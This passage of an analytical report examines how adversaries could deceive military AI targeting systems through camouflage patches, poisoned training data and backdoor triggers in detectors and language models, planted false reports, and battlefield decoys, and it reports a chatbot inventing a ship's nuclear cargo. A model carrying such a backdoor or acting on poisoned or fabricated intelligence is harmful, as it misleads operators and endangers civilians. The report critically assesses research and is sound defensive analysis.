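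Newer methods weaken RAND's case somewhat. Zhang and colleagues used a 2019 method for computing patches and considered it infeasible to work a pattern into a vehicle's camouflage paint. The full wrap on the model car is an attempt to do that. It may work better at a distance, because a pattern that covers the whole vehicle can use larger shapes. Until somebody repeats the test on a full-size vehicle, though, the result shows only that the idea is worth taking seriously.

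Another drawback of bright computed patterns is that people notice them. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, tries to avoid this by making vehicles resemble their surroundings. On stored images, this cut a standard detection score by more than 38 per cent. One version copies the ground next to the vehicle, so the vehicle would need repainting whenever it moved. The other copies something common to the whole area, such as the sky for an aircraft. The paper claims only promising results for use on real objects.

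Small printed patches seem a poor way to hide a vehicle seen from well above, as RAND judged. The evidence for RAND's broader judgement is weaker, because nobody has tested a full-surface pattern on a real military vehicle with a military camera. Zhang and colleagues themselves expected the risk to change as methods improved.

They left false positives for later work, and the physical trials of 2026 also tested only ways to hide things. Several of the obstacles look smaller for an adversary who wants to cause false alarms. A pattern on open ground does not have to fit on a roof or move with a vehicle, so it can be as large as the field allows. A pattern that fools the detector in only 1 per cent of video frames is almost useless for hiding a vehicle, but it would produce a false alarm every 3.3 seconds on average. The operator could ignore detections that last for a single frame, but would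 then also discard the occasional glimpses that RAND counts on to find a vehicle under a patch that hides it in 99 per cent of frames.

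## Experiments on poisoned training data and false reports

A printed patch has to fool a detector that is already trained, and small patches often failed to do so outdoors. An adversary who can alter the training data can instead make the detector learn to respond to a mark the adversary chooses. The mark does not need fine computed detail, so it could be large and plain enough for the detector to recognize when it is printed and seen from a distance.

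### Wrong labels and hidden triggers

The simplest poisoning attack, called label flipping, changes the labels on objects in training pictures. If an adversary relabels launchers as lorries throughout a training set, the model will confuse the two. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), label flipping lowers a model's overall performance, so an operator can notice it by testing the model on correctly labelled pictures.

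A backdoor is harder to find. Suppose an operator has 10,000 labelled drone photographs, and an adversary alters 200 of them. In 100, the adversary adds a yellow square to a launcher's roof and deletes the launcher's label. In the other 100, the adversary adds a red triangle to empty ground and labels that spot as a launcher. The model then minimizes its loss by reporting ordinary launchers, ignoring those with a yellow square, and reporting a launcher wherever a red triangle appears. In wartime, a yellow square painted on a real launcher would cause a false negative, and a sheet with a red triangle in an empty field would cause a false positive.

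Ordinary tests would not reveal the poisoning. If the operator tests the model on 1,000 clean photographs, it scores as well as an unpoisoned model because none of the photographs contains either mark. Testing it on pictures set aside from the poisoned collection is even less useful, because the model's answers match the adversary's false labels and the test counts the planted errors as correct.

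Both attacks require access to the labels. A clean-label attack makes subtle changes to the pictures and leaves the labels unchanged. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) explain in *AutoDetect* that this attack is more realistic because the adversary needs only the raw pictures, but that the changes must escape human notice and still affect the model.

### TNO's poisoned vehicle detectors

Liezenga and colleagues work at TNO, the Dutch institute that also tested computed patterns on infrared video. Few collections of military pictures are public, so the team built its own, MilCivVeh, from online material. It has 1,456 pictures with 2,438 labelled civilian cars, military trucks and tanks.

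The researchers used an existing attack called BadDet. They put a small colourful patch in the top-left corner of 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the training pictures and changed the label of every object in those pictures to "military truck". If the attack works, the detector labels every vehicle in a new picture as a military truck when the picture contains the same patch. A civilian car then becomes a false positive, and a tank becomes a false negative for an operator looking for tanks. The researchers did not test whether poisoning could make the detector miss vehicles entirely or report them on empty ground.

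The table gives the range of results for nine patch sizes. The F1 score combines the share of real objects that a detector finds with the share of its reports that are right.

| Detector | Training pictures poisoned | F1 score on clean pictures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | 94% | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77–86% | 17–29% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62–75% | 35–52% |
| YOLOv10 | None | 95% | – |
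| YOLOv10 | 20% | 88–92% | 5–10% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 80–86% | 17–39% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 65–77% | 37–50% |

The attack succeeded about half the time at best, and only after the adversary had altered 40 per cent of the data. Altering that much made the detector so much worse on clean pictures that any ordinary test would have raised suspicion.

The patch may have had very little effect. Liezenga and colleagues found that, in many cases, the detectors mistook vehicles for military trucks at least as frequently in clean pictures as in pictures with the patch. They think the false labels, rather than the patch, probably caused most of the errors. In that case, the attack was closer to label flipping than to a working backdoor. A fairer measure of success would subtract the error rate on clean pictures, much as Shrestha and colleagues subtracted the effect of ordinary decals.

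The team still concludes that military detectors are vulnerable to BadDet, and argues that even a success rate of 17 per cent could cause trouble in an operation. The first claim goes beyond the results, which don't show that an adversary could trigger the errors with a patch. However, in the original BadDet experiments, with 30 per cent of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded 49 and 76 per cent of the time on two much larger collections of everyday photographs. Testing on a larger military collection might give a clearer answer. MilCivVeh also consists mostly of pictures taken from the ground, in which vehicles look large, whereas they look small from a drone overhead.

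### Finding poisoned pictures by reconstruction error

The same team designed AutoDetect to find pictures with patches before anyone trains a model on them. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers and rebuilds it from them. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well but makes larger errors on a strange patch.

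AutoDetect measures the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture at every pixel. It averages this error over each square of 25 by 25 pixels and keeps the square with the highest average. It flags the picture if that square's error is unusually high compared with squares from a sample of clean pictures. For MilCivVeh, the clean sample contained only 99 pictures, few enough for a person to check by hand. The autoencoder needed no military pictures.

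The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a random poisoned picture gets a higher score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. On MilCivVeh, AutoDetect reached 0.94 and PAD, an existing method for locating patches, reached 0.90. PAD was much slower and did far worse on the everyday photographs.

Half the pictures in these tests were poisoned, which would be an unusually high share in practice. On one collection of everyday photographs, AutoDetect classified 95 per cent of the pictures correctly. If it misclassifies 5 per cent of both clean and poisoned pictures, and the operator applies it to the 10,000 drone photographs in the example above, it will flag 190 of the 200 poisoned pictures and 490 clean ones. Only 28 per cent of the flagged pictures would be poisoned. The tool would still be useful,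 because checking 680 pictures takes far less time than checking 10,000, and the engineers can do it without the time pressure of a decision to fire.

In tests on everyday photographs with the usual square size, AutoDetect scored 0.50 on patches 10 pixels wide, no better than guessing. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that patches this small can poison a model, but in their own attack on YOLOv10, with 30 per cent of the data poisoned, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate, at 39 per cent. The patches may have contributed little at any size, so this result does not show that small ones work, but it gives no good reason to ignore them.

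AutoDetect also did worse on a picture of a banana with a white border than on a chessboard pattern, apparently because the border has little contrast. A plain painted square might be even harder to detect. Because the method looks for odd patches, it does not protect against false labels on otherwise normal pictures.

### 250 documents among billions of words

Language models learn from far more data than object detectors do, mostly text from the public web. An adversary could never control 20 per cent of it. Researchers used to think that larger models were safer, because the same amount of poison would make up a smaller share of their training data.

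*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes data-poisoning experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). Larger models received more training text, up to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, each containing normal text followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and to write normally otherwise.

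The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. The trigger raised it by more than 200, and a rise of more than 50 meant noticeably worse text.

The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. The team found a similar pattern when it trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training, where the researchers taught a model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

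If the same holds for object detectors, TNO's percentages look less reassuring. A fifth of the MilCivVeh training pictures is fewer than 300, which would be easy to overlook in a collection of a million. But text experiments alone can't show that object detectors behave the same way, and TNO's attack did not reliably work as a backdoor even at 40 per cent.

### What the gibberish trigger does not show about targeting

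If a decision-support system answers a report with random words, the analyst will notice that something is wrong and can read the report directly. The attack delays the analyst but doesn't make the system miss a launcher or report one that isn't there. A useful backdoor for targeting would leave the answer fluent and change one fact, such as whether vehicles are present at a site.

The German and harmful-request tests show that a trigger can produce coherent changes in behaviour. But a switch of language is also obvious, and the harmful-request test required access to the fine-tuning data. Anthropic notes in its account of the study that earlier work had found more complex behaviours harder to plant than gibberish. ExecutiveGov, an American trade site, reports that 250 documents are enough for a language model "of any size", but the study covered only models up to 13 billion parameters.

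The adversary also needs the trigger to reach the model when it matters, so someone would have to put the phrase into an intercepted message or a social media post that the system later reads. The planted behaviour must also survive the several further stages of training that turn a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic versions of those stages. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

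*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that earlier studies of poisoned web text tested only what chatbots write, not whether an AI agent carries out a harmful action. A system that automatically adds a site to a target list is more like an agent than a chatbot, so experiments that made chatbots write gibberish are at best indirect evidence of how it would behave.

### How many web comments it would take

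Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting text into the training data at all. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer, so the exact number of documents matters less than it seems.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would get through. They multiplied three probabilities:

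P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

Their estimates were 3.4, 71.9 and 5.5 per cent, which multiply to 0.13 per cent. At that rate, an adversary would have to try about 190,000 random pages to place 250 poisoned documents. An adversary who skipped pages without comments would need only about 6,300 successful posts. A state with automated accounts could do this, although some sites require users to log in, and the web crawler must visit the chosen pages. To avoid harming real websites, the researchers inserted the comments into stored copies of pages, so their figures don't account for moderators deleting spam.

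Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but kept about two thirds of false claims written in ordinary prose. Such rewriting therefore makes plain false claims more attractive to an attacker, relative to a gibberish backdoor.

The team then trained small models on false comments that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models' output came to favour the same company. Later training on clean conversations removed much of this bias, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of it, while a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 per cent. Current commercial models are far larger, which suggests that the effect of false claims in web text may fade, though the researchers tested only one training recipe.

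### False reports given to a finished model

An adversary can avoid all these obstacles by planting false information in the reports given to a trained model instead of poisoning its training data. The adversary may also put instructions to the model in the reports, hidden from human readers.

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how nine language models handle bad intelligence. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945 and removed the names of countries, places and weapons. Each model acted as a tactical commander and proposed a course of action. Three language models then scored the proposals on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the right targets and allocating forces well each made up 30 per cent of the score, while protecting one's own troops and timing each made up 20 per cent.

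The researchers spoiled the scenarios by either deleting sentences or replacing facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored as follows.

| Scenario | Decision quality |
|---|---|
| Complete information | 0.84 |
| 20% missing | 0.82 |
| 40% missing | 0.74 |
| 60% missing | 0.52 |
| 40% contradictory | 0.48 |

False reports did much more damage than the same amount of missing information. Removing 40 per cent of the information lowered the score by 0.10 points, while contradictory reports at the same rate lowered it by 0.36. The two figures are only roughly comparable, since one test removed whole sentences and the other replaced individual facts.

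Li and colleagues also read the models' answers and found that when information was missing, models often relied on the remaining numbers, for example by comparing troop counts and ignoring terrain and civilians. When reports conflicted, models tended to pick one arbitrarily and ignore the contradiction instead of weighing the sources' credibility. This is the most worrying result for a system that fuses intelligence, because the model may pick the planted report.

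The benchmark has serious limits as evidence on false negatives and false positives. It scores whole plans, so a fall from 0.84 to 0.48 does not show how many targets the model missed or invented. The study also does not compare the models with human officers, who would presumably do worse too if 40 per cent of their facts were wrong. The researchers criticise the models for not expressing doubt or asking for confirmation, but the scoring rubric has no category for either. Three of the nine models also served as the judges, though they followed checklists written by military law experts. In a check on 27 scenarios, the judges agreed with each other 87 per cent of the time.

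Few adversaries could falsify 40 per cent of what a commander reads, but they would choose which facts to falsify, whereas the experiment chose them at random. One false report about the only bridge across a river might matter more than ten about the weather. A test with a single well-chosen lie would therefore be more informative about deception than the published results.

Repetition can make a false report more convincing. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case in which one AI tool summarises a fictional missile strike from an exercise, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing as background. An officer then sees three consistent products that all derive from one invented event. Something similar happened without AI in 1979, when someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded attack scenario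 beyond the headquarters of North American air defence. American fighters took off, but built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, is the clearest known large-scale attempt to feed false reports to language models. Hershkovitz (2026) explains in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, that the network places manipulated material in open sources, including several language editions of Wikipedia. The material may then enter training data, or a chatbot may find it while searching for an answer.

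ExecutiveGov reports that Atlantic Council researchers found popular chatbots citing websites linked to the network. The material does reach chatbots, but citations alone are weak evidence of influence, since a chatbot may cite a website to reject its claim. The finding also doesn't show whether the falsehoods changed the models themselves or only turned up in a search.

The Pravda network spreads propaganda on political subjects that also receive a great deal of accurate reporting. But if three planted posts about tanks in a small village are the only public reports about the place, a model that searches for the village will find nothing else. False tactical reports may therefore be more effective than propaganda, although none of the evidence on Pravda tests this.

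### Mixing open-source and classified data

Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, published *The Data Is the Target* on 19 November 2026, and Homeland Security News Wire reposted part of it. The article is by Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco, who, in Probasco's case, also co-wrote *Beyond Targeting*. They argue that decision-support systems generally work better with more data, which tempts armed forces to mix their own intelligence with commercial and public information. They warn that each added source gives an adversary another place to insert forgeries, which AI makes easy to produce. Their example, the Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded, is weak support for this because, according to Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine*, the chatbot itself invented the nuclear cargo.

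How much harm a false report can do depends largely on how the operator combines sources, as with the sensors in RAND's vignette. If a public report is enough to put a site on the target list, every social media feed gives the adversary another way to cause false alarms. If a military sensor must confirm the report first, a planted post alone can only waste a satellite pass. Extra sources can also expose a deception, but only if the person or model using them weighs them against each other, which the models in WARBENCH mostly did not do.

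A false public post reporting that a convoy has left a village could cause a false negative by making a model lower the site's priority, even if a radar image from that morning shows the vehicles. The system would then miss a convoy that it would have found using the military data alone. An operator can reduce this risk by letting public reports add sites to the list for checking but never remove them, though this produces more false alarms.

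Decoys and false radio messages reach military sensors directly, so keeping public data out does not make a system safe. Armed forces had to judge their sources long before anyone combined public and military databases, and an intelligence officer who reads a report usually knows where it came from. A language model's summary may omit the source, and the officer then cannot tell whether a claim came from a satellite image or an anonymous post.

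### How an adversary could reach military data

There seems to be no public case of an adversary poisoning a military model in use. Hershkovitz calls data poisoning a practical method and no longer a hypothetical vulnerability, but none of Hershkovitz's four main cases involves a military system, and one is a research study on doses of the drug warfarin. Secrecy may hide real attacks, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen.

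The easiest way to poison a military detector is probably through the data and models that armed forces take from outside. TNO's researchers say that building military detectors without public datasets or ready-made models is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. An adversary could therefore poison a public collection of vehicle pictures, or upload a backdoored model to a site where developers share them, and wait for a defence contractor to download it. The adversary would not know who had downloaded it, or whether later training had removed the backdoor.

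Adversaries could also poison military AI through commercial language models. A former US official told CNN that internal intelligence tools are often "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Business Today. If so, false claims in public web text could reach military users without anyone breaking into a military network. But millions of civilians would be using the same poisoned model, and any of them might discover the fault first.

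Labels and fine-tuning data are harder to reach, but they matter more because the sets are smaller. Souly and colleagues note that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, but that few researchers have studied how feasible this is. An intelligence service that recruits one labeller could alter a few hundred pictures without hacking anything. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* suggests that the United States might covertly degrade rivals' AI, and warns that it must expect rivals to do the same.

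An intruder could also change stored intelligence directly. Frank Bradley, the commander of US special operations forces, has warned that hostile AI agents could in the future quietly alter information inside military databases, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Американские военные больше не знают, чему верить*.

Adversaries can poison training data without access to the operator's computers. They might change how their vehicles look in training images, according to an article by the Modern War Institute at West Point cited by ExecutiveGov. Suppose an army paints a broad white stripe on every tank for two years and lets foreign satellites and drones photograph them. The operator's analysts correctly label the vehicles as tanks, but the detector may learn to rely on the stripe because it is the easiest feature to recognise. On the first day of a war, the army paints over the stripes to cause false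 negatives and paints stripes on old lorries to cause false positives.

This would be a clean-label attack made with ordinary paint. It could go undetected in every peacetime test, because the test pictures would also show the stripes. The attack would fail if the operator also trained the detector on pictures of the same tanks from other armies or from before the adversary added the stripes. The adversary could not check whether the detector had learned to rely on the stripes, but the attempt would cost little more than the paint.

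## Reports from the wars in Ukraine and Iran

In late May 2026, Ukrainian social media channels published pictures of Russian army trucks painted with black and white stripes. The Russians apparently hoped that the AI on Ukrainian drones would fail to recognise the trucks. Ukraine was the operator and Russia the adversary, and the Russians were using the paint against a weapon in daily use, which no laboratory test can reproduce. But nobody outside the Ukrainian forces can see how the drones' models classified the trucks. With any report from the front, a reader has to ask whether an AI system was involved, whether it made a mistake, and who is making the claim.

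### Zebra stripes against the Hornet

When the stripes appeared, Ukraine was attacking Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, according to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government. One of the weapons was the Hornet, an American polystyrene drone that costs about $6,000. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian article based on reporting by The Telegraph, gives the price as $4,600. The Hornet's software learned to find targets by training on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military vehicles. Tochnyi, a group that monitors the war from public images, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May.

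Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels, so stripes missing from its training pictures would certainly affect it. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution", meaning they no longer look like the pictures the model learned from. Both were reasoning from how such models work in general, and neither reported a test on a Hornet.

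De Cubber also said that military models have to stay narrow. A model trained to find military buses should not flag school buses, and Hornets look for targets on roads that civilians use too. Keeping models narrow protects civilians, but it also makes paint more effective, because a model that accepts only close matches is more likely to miss a painted truck. Lowering the detection threshold would let the model detect some of the striped trucks it misses, but it would also flag some civilian trucks.

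The stripes could matter at some stages of an attack and not at others. The Hornet reportedly has a "choose-and-forget" mode, in which AI may flag an object, a person selects it, and the drone flies in to strike. Stripes might stop the AI from flagging a truck. They would hardly fool a person watching the video, and Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) notes that they make a truck more conspicuous to human observers. In the final approach, the software has to follow the selected object, which is a different task from recognising a truck, and bold stripes might make the object easier to follow.

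Thermal cameras are another problem for the Russians, since they detect heat from the engine whatever the colour of the paint. The Ukrainian publication Defense Express, quoted by Vesti.bg, thought a pilot with a thermal camera might not notice the stripes. So the paint would help most when pilots use ordinary cameras and leave the searching to the AI. That could happen if one person oversees several Hornets at once, which RFE/RL says the design may allow. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology initiative, insists that a human always authorises the strike, but this doesn't help when both the AI and the pilot have missed the truck.

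Some Ukrainian experts dismissed the stripes, according to UNIAN's *Камуфляж "под зебру" может обмануть украинские дроны*. They argued that the "dazzle" paint of the First World War was meant to mislead optical rangefinders, worked only for large ships at long distances, and makes almost no sense against machine vision, which works on different principles. Their history is right, but it doesn't answer Humphreys, because a pattern designed for one purpose can still confuse a model that has never seen it. In the outdoor and simulated trials of patches, the effects of ordinary decals and random patterns ranged from almost none to severe, so argument alone can't settle whether the stripes work.

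Humphreys expected any particular paint scheme to work only briefly. Ukraine would have to retrain its classifier on thousands of pictures of striped trucks, and the Russians could then change the pattern. RFE/RL found a later picture of a truck with black and white swirls, which may be such a change. Brave1's spokesman said the Russians were continuously testing new camouflage and the Ukrainians were continuously adapting, but declined to give specifics.

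A paint pattern probably works for less time when more trucks have it. If half the traffic is striped, Ukrainian drones will film thousands of examples within weeks. Painting only a few trucks slows the collection of pictures but protects only those few. Engineers might also get training examples faster by drawing stripes on their old pictures of plain trucks.

### Tyres on bombers

The Russians had tried something similar with aircraft. In August 2023, satellite images showed car tyres covering the wings and fuselages of Tu-95MS bombers at the Engels-2 air base. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called tyres on wings a "classic unclassified example" of concealment. She said that with the tyres there, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane".

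Moore's remark is the nearest thing to official confirmation that a cheap disguise of this kind works against AI, but later accounts have exaggerated it. Libertad Digital reported that Central Command officials had confirmed that the tyres confused the vision models of Ukrainian cruise missiles. In the words RFE/RL quotes, Moore spoke of computer vision models in general and didn't mention any missile. The US military had quite possibly tested its own models on pictures of the bombers. If so, the result was a false negative in an American test, which is little evidence of whether a Ukrainian missile ever missed a bomber because of the tyres.

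Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on the ground at its bases to draw missiles to empty concrete. Painting an outline is about the cheapest way to cause a false positive. The outline has no height and no heat of its own, so it could fool only a hurried analyst or a system that relies on overhead images.

### Mannequins at false firing positions

Pictures that appeared in November 2026 show pickups parked beside roads in occupied Ukraine, with mannequins in helmets and camouflage behind dummy machine guns. The decoys imitate the mobile teams that Russia uses to shoot down drones. Some of the vehicles no longer run, according to UA.News' *Occupiers are placing dummy machine-gunners on old cars to distract Ukrainian drones* (2026). The Russians have also built small shelters and dugouts along the roads and put mannequins in them.

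The claim that the mannequins are meant for AI comes from the Ukrainian side. The Moscow Times' *Россия стала использовать фальшивые позиции с манекенами солдат* (2026) traces the story to two Telegram channels. The pro-war Russian channel that published the photographs said only that the dummies were meant to distract attack drones, and that it was hard to tell how well they worked. Exilenova+, a Ukrainian channel, added that they were aimed at drones that recognise and attack targets by themselves. Focus, a Ukrainian news site, reported that analysts at Militarnyi, a Ukrainian military site, also thought this was probably the purpose. The analysts' source did not explain what the dummies were for.

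Ukraine struck several such teams in May, along with the trucks they were guarding, so a dummy team might well draw a drone away from a real one. A dummy gunner could also make a drone pilot choose another road. Both effects are possible whether a person or a model is looking for targets. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026), which repeats the account in The Moscow Times, says there are no reliable data on effectiveness. It also relays claims by Russian military bloggers that Ukraine is using a newer drone, the Hornet-2, which can find targets independently. If the claims are true, a mannequin could fool the drone's targeting system as well as a pilot, though a thermal camera should show that the mannequin is cold.

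### What decoys cost

Russia also buys factory-made decoys. El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* reports that The Telegraph found advertisements for inflatable fighter jets, armoured vehicles, artillery and missile launchers, many of them made in China. Some of the aircraft cost a few hundred dollars. The manufacturers say some models imitate the heat and radio emissions of the real equipment, and they also sell hangars that give off heat as though something were inside.

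Those claims come from sales material. If they are true, the better inflatables could mislead a heat camera and a radio receiver at the same time, so combining data from the two sensors would offer little protection. It is also unclear how many inflatable decoys Russia has bought. It spent at least 48 million roubles on them in 2021, before the full-scale invasion. Since then it has imported at least 10 billion roubles' worth of Chinese goods under the customs code that covers such decoys, but the code also covers sports equipment and inflatables for tourists.

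Since 2024 Russia has mixed unarmed decoy drones, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, with its armed ones. Both decoys carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar so strongly that a small drone looks like an armed one. War on the Rocks cites media reports that half of the drones in these attacks are decoys. Two unnamed military sources confirmed to Euromaidan Press in October 2025 that Ukraine also uses decoy drones (*Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them*). They said that Russian crews fire at the decoys, and that armed drones fly past while the crews reload.

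Prices given by War on the Rocks show when a decoy pays for itself.

| Decoy | Price | What it may draw | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gerbera or Parodiya drone | Under $10,000 | Western surface-to-air missile | Several hundred thousand to several million dollars |
| Gerbera or Parodiya drone | Under $10,000 | Ukrainian Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 |
| High-end inflatable armoured vehicle | $10,000 to $100,000 | Javelin anti-tank missile | About $217,000 |
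| High-end inflatable armoured vehicle | $10,000 to $100,000 | Small attack drone | $400 |

The decoys are cost-effective against expensive missiles but may not be against cheap drones. The decoy maker who wrote the article estimates that a decoy meant to use up small attack drones should cost a fraction of $400, and he knows of no disposable electronic decoy in use at that price. A scrapped pickup with a mannequin on it may come closer to that price than any decoy a manufacturer sells. However, a decoy that costs more than the drone it attracts is still worth having if it saves a real launcher.

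None of these accounts shows whether an AI system mistook the decoys for real weapons. A radar crew that fires at a Gerbera may have no AI, and may fire even if it suspects a decoy, because it can't risk letting an armed drone through. The decoys do harm by causing more alarms than the available interceptors can handle, much as 200 decoy launchers can overwhelm analysts who have time for 150 checks.

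### A false radio call at Pokrovsk

The War on the Rocks article gives the clearest account of a successful deception in this war, though it involved no AI. In January 2025 its author was serving in a Ukrainian command post near Pokrovsk. His side did not know whether it still held a certain trench, but knew that the Russians were listening to the trench's radio. From the command post he radioed for help, pretending to be in the trench. The response revealed that the Russians held it. Two minutes after the call, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker with an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, to check the position.

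He is the only witness, and he now sells deception equipment. But his account is better evidence than any photograph of a striped truck, because he could watch the enemy react straight after the call. Nobody has published similar evidence of a model being deceived. The deceiver would have to see the model's output, or at least see a drone dive at a mannequin while a real gun team stood nearby.

The effect of deception is harder to judge in larger operations. Ukraine's Third Army Corps says it used false signatures and misleading stories in Operation Vivaldi in September 2026, and its commander called deception a key factor in the success. But the corps also struck Russian jamming equipment and drone pilots, and says it helped disrupt or suppress about 20,000 drones, so its forces might have retaken the same ground without deception.

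### Kosovo and the problem of counting

Winning a war and searching the battlefield afterwards doesn't necessarily settle how many targets were hit. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslav forces in Kosovo for 78 days, and the Yugoslavs put out dummy tanks and guns. That September, NATO said its aircraft had hit 93 tanks. In May 2000 Newsweek reported that US Air Force investigators on the ground had found only 14 destroyed tanks, and evidence for just 58 of the 744 strikes that NATO had counted as confirmed. NATO had based its figure on cockpit video and satellite pictures as well as wrecks, and its defenders argued that the Yugoslavs had towed many wrecks away.

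Decoys are one of several possible explanations for the gap between 93 and 14. Where no wreck was found, the bomb may have hit a dummy, missed, or hit a tank that its crew later recovered. The dispute predates modern machine vision, and pilots and analysts identified the targets. It is relevant here because the people who counted could not agree even with full access to the ground and to NATO's records. Outsiders who try to judge striped trucks from Telegram have neither kind of access.

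### Why the Ukrainian cases remain open

| Case | Was AI involved? | Did the AI err? | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped trucks | Probably, on some drones | Not known | Outside experts expect some effect, others almost none |
| Tyres on bombers | Not known for actual attacks | Some models do, in general | A former US official |
| Mannequins | Presumed | Not known | Ukrainian channels and analysts |
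| Inflatables | Not reported | Not known | Sellers claim realistic signatures |
| Decoy drones | Not reported | Not known | Military sources and media describe the effect on air defences |

Secrecy explains much of this. If the stripes work, Ukraine does not want to publicize it, and Russia does not want to reveal which pattern Ukraine should train its AI on. Propaganda, by contrast, encourages publicity. A story about Russians dressing mannequins to fool AI makes the Russians look desperate and the drones formidable, which benefits Ukraine and the drones' makers even if the mannequins are meant to fool human pilots.

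The number of articles also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. UNN repeats The Moscow Times, which repeats two Telegram channels, and all the reports, whatever their language, describe much the same few photographs.

The most basic problem is the lack of a comparison group. A photograph of a striped truck, whether burnt-out or intact, doesn't show whether the stripes work. A fair test would compare the share of striped trucks hit with the share of plain trucks hit on the same roads in the same weeks. The 130 strikes located in May can't be used for this test, because the striped trucks became known only at the end of the month and nobody has published how many trucks used the roads.

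Even good records might not be enough to show whether the paint works. Suppose that 5 per cent of trucks are striped and that drones hit 130 trucks in a month. If the paint does nothing, 6 or 7 of those trucks should be striped. Chance alone would produce two or fewer only about 4 per cent of the time, so a count that low would be fair evidence that the paint works. But if the paint halved a truck's risk, a count that low would occur only about a third of the time, so in most months an analyst would miss a very useful effect. The striped trucks might also carry more valuable loads or travel at safer hours, which would distort the comparison.

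New America lists measuring deception as one of the things democratic armed forces must improve. The two armies in Ukraine presumably know more than they publish, but each has only part of the data. Ukraine can search its drones' video for striped trucks that the software missed, while Russia knows how many striped trucks it sent out and how many came back.

### A school in Iran

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran produced two serious targeting and intelligence errors in which public accounts describe no adversary role. In late February, a missile hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that an intelligence analyst's note about the site had been overlooked and that military computer systems did not share information with each other, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands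 of targets*.

At the time, the US military was using AI to select targets on a large scale. Air Force Times reported that in the first 24 hours, software generated hundreds of coordinates and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. When Air Force Times published its report, it was still unclear whether a person had verified the target.

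This was a false positive in a campaign that relied on AI, but neither account describes a model mistaking a school for a military building. If the record was out of date, software could have processed it correctly and still put the school on the target list. Better image recognition helps only if someone runs it on a recent image. An adversary could exploit the same weakness without forging anything, by moving its forces out of a site that the operator's records still show as occupied.

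### The Chinese ship

The second episode was the near-boarding of a Chinese ship that spring. If the public account is right, the AI did make the mistake in this case. CNN first reported the episode on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

The error began when an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, on the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the cargo was components for a nuclear weapons programme. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'*, which summarises CNN's report, notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government one.

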